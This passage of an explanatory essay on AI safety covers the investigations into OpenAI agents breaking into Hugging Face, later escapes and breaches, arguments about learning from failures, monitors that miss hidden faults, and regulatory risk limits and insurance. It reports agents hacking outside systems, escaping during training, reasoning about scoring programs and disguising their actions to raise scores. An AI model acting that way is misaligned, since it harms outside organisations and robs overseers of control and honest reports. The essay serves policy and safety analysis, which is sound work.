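The two investigations also differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI lists the agents' search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack and their reasoning about the scoring program as another factor. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted information about the scoring program. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main motive.

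METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its wording, though it stands by its conclusions. Air-crash investigators, by contrast, don't need an airline's invitation. METR has called for independent investigations in which outsiders could search training data for earlier incidents of the same kind and remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

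In November OpenAI announced a trial that goes some way towards this. Inc. Russia reports that METR and three other organisations will get access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. But one of them, Apollo Research, is allowed to study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material.

### Did other people find out?

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the breach on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published their 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders therefore know a lot about this one incident.

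They may know much less about the others. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports his allegation that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Infobae reports that OpenAI had made 27 cases public, which would be about a third. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI company has found.

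Disclosure was slow elsewhere too. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In June an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government received a report only in September. By METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete has recently been doubling about every four months, so a warning that arrives three months late may describe systems that developers are about to replace.

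One disclosure may encourage others. Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta both reported break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. What happened to OpenAI may have prompted them to look, as a warning shot should, though the timing doesn't prove it.

People also have to agree on what a disaster has taught them. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world, because highly capable agents can now work around technical controls and do dangerous things that nobody told them to do. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

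If OpenAI had simply been careless, other companies could conclude that they have little to fear as long as they take more care. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta make that hard to believe. But California has a point about carelessness, and OpenAI partly concedes it. In its public summary it wrote that early signs "should have" triggered a faster response. (In the technical report of the same day, it wrote "could have".)

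### What OpenAI changed

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model that drove the attack. It has since separated its test environments more strictly from the internet. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, whenever it trains or tests the model with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have stopped the test on 27 June.

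OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. It found that restoring ChatGPT's normal instructions and the software around the model could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That helps ChatGPT's users, but the danger could return whenever someone runs such a model without those protections.

OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release and held back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report. On 20 September an agent escaped during a training session, and five days later OpenAI announced a broader pause. Infobae reports that, according to California, this pause lasted only five days and work had resumed by 1 October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved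 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Shelving the model is the best evidence that OpenAI learned something, because the company gave up a product, and presumably revenue, before the model could harm a customer. The September escape suggests otherwise, since it came after two months of repairs. OpenAI did react faster this time. It announced a pause within five days, whereas the July disclosure came almost two months after the message board was first seen. But it had resumed training before it could reliably contain its agents, and if California is right about the dates, it did so again within days of the second failure.

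### What governments changed

Governments have done less. In September, leading AI companies signed an agreement with the White House to develop AI responsibly, but it is nonbinding, so it works only if they choose to follow it.

California and New York have laws that require AI developers to assess and report dangers, but both states passed them before the July breach, so the breach cannot have caused them. The laws are evidence against the unnamed executive's view, because they show that governments can act on AI without a Chernobyl. He could reply that reports and safety plans fall far short of the intervention he had in mind.

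California sued OpenAI in direct response to the breach. Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, and is asking for financial penalties and court orders that would change how it works, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If he wins, a court could impose corrections without a new law.

The lawsuit could also make it harder to learn from the next failure. Bonta drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, according to KPBS. A company that expects its reports to be used as evidence against it has a reason to write fewer. Legislators can reduce this problem by making reports compulsory and setting harsher penalties for companies that hide incidents than for those that admit them.

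This modest response fits the executive's prediction that governments won't intervene forcefully before a much larger disaster, but it doesn't confirm his view that they would respond well to one.

### The climber and the chalk

The case for learning from small failures assumes that correcting them makes people safer. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues that safety measures could instead make the eventual disaster worse.

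The three philosophers imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher before she falls, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. They think giving it to her would be irresponsible.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
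- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures mean that AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not provide the safety measures. The argument does not cover measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising the instruments doesn't help them become more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is wrong.

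By their definition, the breach of Hugging Face was not a failure, because it didn't kill anyone. OpenAI's repairs could therefore delay the first deadly failure until the company has built much stronger systems.

The argument can hold even if the later failure is not certain. Suppose that without a safety measure, AI will certainly fail soon and kill 10,000 people, while with the measure it may fail later and kill 1 million. The measure reduces expected deaths only if it cuts the chance of failure below 1 per cent. But if the later failure would kill 20,000, any chance below 50 per cent is enough. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how quickly the harm grows as AI becomes more powerful.

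Cappelen and colleagues doubt the optimistic reply that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because every safety measure relies at some point on fallible people or equipment. OpenAI's alarm on 27 June, for example, relied on the staff who answered it. They add that near-perfect safety requires ever greater precision, while causing damage requires none. Even if safety and danger grow at the same average rate, danger will sometimes get ahead, and the results will be worse the later this happens.

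These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't show that developers have to keep building more powerful systems. Safety measures postpone a failure to a more dangerous stage only if developers do so. A limit on AI's capabilities would keep AI from reaching that stage, and Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument might support restrictions on hardware or a ban on some research. Their argument is therefore a better objection to the monitoring that let OpenAI resume training than to its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

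Another reply is to limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures, such as developing a drug against a virus an AI system is about to release, but they doubt that such measures could keep up with the worst disasters. They also warn that these measures might make the timing of failures less predictable, which could raise the average damage. For example, suppose the damage equals the square of AI's power. A failure at power 5 does 25 units of damage, but if it is equally likely to happen at power 2 or power 8, the average damage is 34.

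They admit that some measures both prevent a fall and soften it, like handles on the rock that the climber can grab on her way down. Several of OpenAI's repairs seem to do both. Stricter separation between computers, for example, makes an escape less likely and limits how far an escaped agent can get.

### What happens after the first fall?

The argument's weakest point is that it compares only first failures. In an example that Cappelen and colleagues discuss, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and people can save only the village. If they do, the first successful attack is on the town and is 15 times as deadly. Obviously, they should save the village anyway.

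A small AI disaster may not prevent a larger one, because the company may repair its test environment and start again, as OpenAI did within days of the crash in early July. If the larger failures will happen anyway, preventing an early one saves lives.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that with AI, nobody can be sure the larger disasters will happen, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. With the example's numbers, and leaving the city aside, losing the village would reduce total deaths only if it raised the town's chance of escaping by more than about 7 percentage points. This answer relies on people learning from the early disaster. Elsewhere in the paper, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could learn from AI failures fast enough to keep up with the technology. If they are right, they have less reason to prefer an early failure.

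They also consider the reply that a more serious first failure would teach people more. They think this only moves the problem, because the same argument applies to every later climb. They consider one version of the reply "somewhat naive" but admit they have no "knock down argument" against it. In that version, a delayed and therefore severe disaster persuades people to give up climbing forever, while a mild one would not.

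The unnamed executive has a similar hope, and expects a disaster on Chernobyl's scale to change policy where smaller incidents have not. But nobody knows how large a disaster would be enough. If 4,000 deaths failed to change policy, someone could then argue that 40,000 would.

### Failures that nobody sees

People can correct only the failures they find. Suppose an AI system has 100 dangerous faults, 90 that monitors can detect and 10 that they can't, and engineers fix 80 of the detectable ones. The system is then safer, because it has 20 faults instead of 100. But half of the remaining faults are undetectable, compared with a tenth before. If only the undetectable faults could lead to an unrecoverable failure, the risk of that failure hasn't changed, even though the safety record looks much better.

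Some faults may go unnoticed because the system hides them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already tried to disguise what they did, though only to improve their scores. OpenAI used what it learned from the breach to improve how its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, but acknowledges that future incidents "may not resemble this one".

Developers can estimate how many failures they miss by planting some deliberately. If monitors catch 90 of 100 planted failures and also find 45 real ones, there were probably about 50 real ones, of which the monitors missed 5. The estimate is reliable only if real failures are as easy to detect as planted ones, so it would be far too low for a system that had learned what the monitors look for.

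## Who may accept such risks for other people, and how much risk is tolerable?

People who die in an AI disaster gain nothing from what others learn from it, and most of them will not have agreed to the risk. The heads of a few companies make many of the decisions about how much danger AI poses to everyone else, and even they may feel they have little choice. Stuart Russell believes each of them "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would replace its chief executive (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

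Adding up benefits and harms does not show who gets which. Suppose an AI system will manage hospital supplies in a country of 10 million people. In its first year it will save 500 lives, but a hidden fault will kill 200 people before engineers correct it. If these benefits and harms are spread evenly across the population, the system lowers each person's risk of death that year by 1 in 20,000 and the fault raises it by 1 in 50,000, so everyone is safer overall.

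Now suppose that all 200 deaths happen on an island of 100,000 people, where the hospital has to use the system but is too remote to benefit from it. The country as a whole still has 300 fewer deaths. But the islanders face a 1 in 500 chance of death and get nothing in return.

### Three ways to judge an imposed risk

If the only test is the greatest total benefit, the system is acceptable in both versions. This test has the merit of counting every life equally, including those of the 500 patients who would otherwise die. It gives the islanders no special claim, because the total is the same whoever bears the harm.

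Another test asks whether each person could reasonably accept the risk in advance, before anyone knows who will be harmed. It can't require everyone's actual agreement, because nearly everything people do puts others at some risk, and one person's refusal could then stop all traffic. Everyone has a good reason to accept the hospital system's risk when it is evenly spread, but the islanders have a good reason to refuse theirs.

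The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from everyone's right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. A woman who never drives still faces some danger from cars, but she benefits from ambulances and deliveries, so she doesn't need to agree separately to the risk from each car.

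Hansson's test requires more than a small net benefit for everyone. Suppose the mainland paid for an extra nurse on the island, who saved slightly more people than the fault killed. The islanders would be slightly better off overall, but they would still bear all the danger while the mainlanders kept nearly all the benefit. It would be fairer to bring the better supplies to the island too, or to try the system first in places that would benefit from it.

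All three tests can therefore permit a recoverable catastrophe. Hansson's test and the test of reasonable acceptance require the people in charge to arrange who benefits before taking the risk. If they get this wrong, the islanders can still protest, claim compensation and vote the government out.

An unrecoverable failure seems fairer at first because everyone on Earth would have the same chance of dying. Such a risk can pass the test of total benefit if the chance is small enough and the gains are large enough, but nobody knows the probabilities, and the result also depends on whether future generations count.

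It is harder to find a risk that everyone could reasonably accept, because people have different amounts to lose. Suppose AI has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone and will otherwise give everyone 20 more years of life. An 80-year-old man with 8 years left would then have about 20 years left on average, so he could reasonably accept the risk. A 20-year-old woman with 60 years left would have only 56 on average, and could reasonably refuse. If the risk were 5 per cent, both would gain on average, but she might still reasonably decline to risk her only life, or her children's.

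Hansson's test is the hardest for an unrecoverable failure to pass. A fair system of risk-taking works over time, because people who bear a risk today benefit later from risks that others bear. Extinction would end that exchange, and a permanent loss of control would leave the survivors unable to correct an unfair one. A defender could say that the bargain was fair when people made it, provided everyone stood to share the gains, but nobody has guaranteed that they will. A farmer who has never used a chatbot would face the same chance of extinction as an AI company's largest shareholder, with far less to gain.

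### The people who would die waiting

The strongest reply is that delay also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it. The man of 80 may die while others wait for a safer system, and Bostrom argues for launching superintelligence early because it could save people like him. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, but a government that forbids a treatment does more than fail to save patients, since it stops them from getting what someone else is willing to provide.

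Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers from work, made a similar point about electricity in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE wrote that electricity kills a number of people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. The argument works for electricity because people can observe both the deaths and the benefits.

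Anyone who makes this reply about AI needs evidence of how many lives AI would save and how soon, since a drug that AI designs in a day may still take years to test on patients. They also need evidence that safer, narrower tools could not find the same drugs.

AI may have to save a very large number of lives to justify the risk of deploying it sooner. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the chance of extinction from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save 360 million lives on average. At today's death rate, some 620 million people would die during those ten years. Deploying AI immediately would therefore save more lives than the delay only if AI could prevent more than 58 per cent of those deaths, starting on the first day. If AI could prevent 10 per cent of them, the delay would save almost six times as many lives as immediate deployment, even without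 counting future generations.

The answer would change if the delay reduced the risk by less. If waiting ten years cut the risk by only half a percentage point, it would save 40 million lives on average, and waiting would be the deadlier choice if AI could prevent more than about 6 per cent of the deaths. So the reply could be right, but that depends on how much safer the delay would make AI as well as on how many deaths AI could prevent through medicine.

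Lack of consent counts against both choices, but in slightly different ways. A dying man can agree to try an experimental drug that endangers only himself, but he cannot accept a risk of extinction on behalf of his neighbours.

### Limits that regulators already use

HSE combines some of these ideas to set limits on risk, which it classes as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. Unless there are exceptional reasons, it rules out unacceptable risks "whatever the level of benefits". People may run a tolerable risk for its benefits, but only if they keep reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

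HSE puts the upper limit for an individual worker at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". A risk of 1 in a million is broadly acceptable in both cases. The limit for workers may be looser because they are paid and can resign.

Most industries stay far below these limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in an accident at work. The public's yearly risk of dying from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million.

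When a risk falls between the limits, operators have to spend money on safety even if the cost is greater than the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of hazardous chemical sites, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that operators might have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. An operator whose risk is close to the upper limit could then have to spend about £16.5 million to prevent one expected death.

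HSE's limits on individual risk give a rough standard for extinction, because each person's chance of dying in a disaster that killed everyone would equal the chance of the disaster. Under the limit for the public, that chance would have to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. The ceiling of 1 per cent a month that Li Gan studied adds up to about 11 per cent a year. If the loss of control he had in mind killed everyone, that ceiling would be more than 1,000 times as high as HSE's limit for the public.

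HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from a study of industrial plants on Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger there, and after improvements ministers judged it just tolerable.

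The guide for inspectors extends this criterion to other death tolls, so an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. The table continues the calculation to much larger disasters and also shows a stricter rule, under which an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare.

| People killed in one accident | Highest tolerable yearly chance, in inverse proportion | Under the stricter rule |
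|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |

These figures for a million deaths are extrapolations from a rule for single industrial sites, and no regulator has adopted them for AI. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Regulators also disagree about how much stricter to be with larger accidents, as TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* points out, and the table shows how much this matters. AI might bring the world much larger benefits than a chemical plant does, which could justify a looser limit, but the irreversibility of extinction would justify a tighter one.

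HSE doesn't apply the numbers mechanically. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure companies, even though the historical risk of death was low. HSE also thinks society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood". In June 2025, HSE said it was republishing its framework and did not intend to change the principles.

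Another of HSE's reasons for refusing a risk may suit AI better than the extrapolated numbers. Britain has banned a few processes because they were very dangerous and no control measure seemed likely to work reliably. One was making or using 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to an AI system that nobody knew how to control, without estimating the chance of a disaster to the nearest 1 in 100 million.

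### Could AI have a numerical limit?

Some researchers want AI regulators to set risk thresholds, which limit both the probability and the severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) contrasts these with two kinds of threshold that are easier to apply. A compute threshold depends on how much computation a developer used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as helping someone acquire a biological weapon.

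A developer could use a risk threshold directly by estimating a model's risk and adding safeguards until the estimate was below the threshold. It could also use the risk threshold to set a capability threshold. It would describe the ways a model might lead to mass deaths, estimate the probability of each, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the total would exceed the risk threshold.

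*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that such limits would focus companies on harm to society and let them compare dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale. A limit set in advance would also stop a company from deciding, once it had a model to sell, that whatever risk it had found was acceptable.

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue against calculations of extinction risk. Hansson makes the related point in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for people outside a field, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their method is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is at least 1 in a million. This is 100 times the experts' figure,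 and almost all of it comes from the chance that they are wrong.

Companies would also have a reason to make their estimates too low. One remedy is to have a different assessor estimate the probability of each step, such as planning a biological attack, acquiring the organism and releasing it. This makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the result. But if all the assessors were too optimistic, their errors would multiply. In a five-step chain, if each assessor's estimate were half the true probability, the final estimate would be 1/32 of the true value.

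For these reasons, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates of risk improve. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose one way to improve these estimates, using methods that engineers use to trace how accidents might happen in nuclear plants. They argue that current assessments of AI often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions.

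In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that companies should disclose when a model exceeds one. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, and some doubted that thresholds suit AI at all. The survey ran in September and October 2024 and had 98 statements. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part. Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

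AI companies rarely say what probability of disaster they would accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies most often express acceptable risk as capability thresholds. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for instance, gives a number of victims but no probability. So an outsider can learn which abilities would make the company add safeguards, but not whether it would release a model with a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing thousands of people.

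Many companies also judge a model by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that they choose different baselines. Measuring risk this way can hide a growing danger. Suppose ten companies release models in turn, each adding 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack. If each company compares its model with the one before, all ten releases look almost harmless, although together they raise the chance by a full percentage point.

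### What people say they would accept

Few surveys have asked the public to choose a level of risk. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, the psychologist Michael Noetel (2026) describes one that did, with 933 Australians. In his paraphrase of the questions, 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years.

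These answers suggest that many people would accept much less risk than is acceptable in the economic models. When Jones assumed that AI would bring fast growth and halve the death rate, the lowest acceptable risk of extinction in his table was 26.5 per cent. The comparison is rough, because "catastrophic" could mean something less than extinction. The question about delay, as Noetel describes it, also does not mention the people who might die during the delay, and mentioning them could have lowered support for it.

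The survey also found that 94 per cent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying. According to Noetel's headline, AI is 4,000 times more dangerous than that. He counts about 150 deaths a year from flying, which implies about 600,000 a year from AI, and he compares this to five airliners crashing every day. The 600,000 is an average that includes the chance of a huge disaster, and far fewer people are actually dying from AI each year.

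His comparison is only as reliable as the forecasts it uses, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 per cent. If the catastrophe killed everyone, even a 2 per cent chance would mean a yearly risk of about 1 in 3,700 for each person, nearly three times HSE's limit for the public.

Australians have also become more worried about AI in general. In a 2026 poll by the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, 64 per cent said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, up 12 points since 2024. The question was about the overall balance, so the result does not show what probability of disaster people would accept.

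Both surveys cover one rich country, but an AI catastrophe could kill people anywhere. Surveys can inform a fair decision, but they are not a substitute for anyone's consent. Even if 80 per cent of the world's population accepted a risk, the other 20 per cent would not have agreed to it.

### Who pays afterwards

If an AI company has to pay for the harm it causes, some of its earnings go to the people harmed. This would bring a recoverable catastrophe closer to passing Hansson's test, though compensation cannot help those who died. Having to pay also gives the company a reason to be careful.

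That reason becomes too weak when the damage could exceed the company's assets. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would gain if the company spent $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million, and it saves money by skipping the safeguard. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it cannot pay what a court might order.

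Compulsory insurance can help with this. If the law required the company to insure itself for $300 billion, an insurer would have to charge at least $3 billion to cover a 1 per cent risk, so the company would do better to buy the safeguard and ask for a lower premium. The insurer would also want to inspect the company's work. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as its model, where operators face clear liability and have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to help companies assess risk better and design safer systems, but does not think they could fully replace regulators.

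Insurers cannot cover a disaster that would leave nobody to file a claim or pay it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls existential risks "obviously" uninsurable on the commercial market.

The law could instead make companies pay for smaller failures that reveal a larger danger. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) discusses Weil's proposal for punitive damages when a company causes a survivable harm linked to an uninsurable one. Suppose a failure does $10 million of damage, and a court finds that the company also ran a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The court could add $100 million in punitive damages, the expected cost of that risk. Courts might not be able to award damages after the disaster itself. But such failures may be hard to find, because nobody would have a reason to sue over an AI system that behaved perfectly until it could take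 control.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that governments insure these risks and charge developers in advance according to how dangerous their systems are. American nuclear operators paid the government a fee for a similar guarantee, but the fee depended only on the size of the plant, so they could not lower it by running the plant more carefully. Under the proposal, AI developers' fees would go back to the industry to fund research on reducing the risks. The fees could therefore make an existential catastrophe less likely, but no government could compensate anyone after one.
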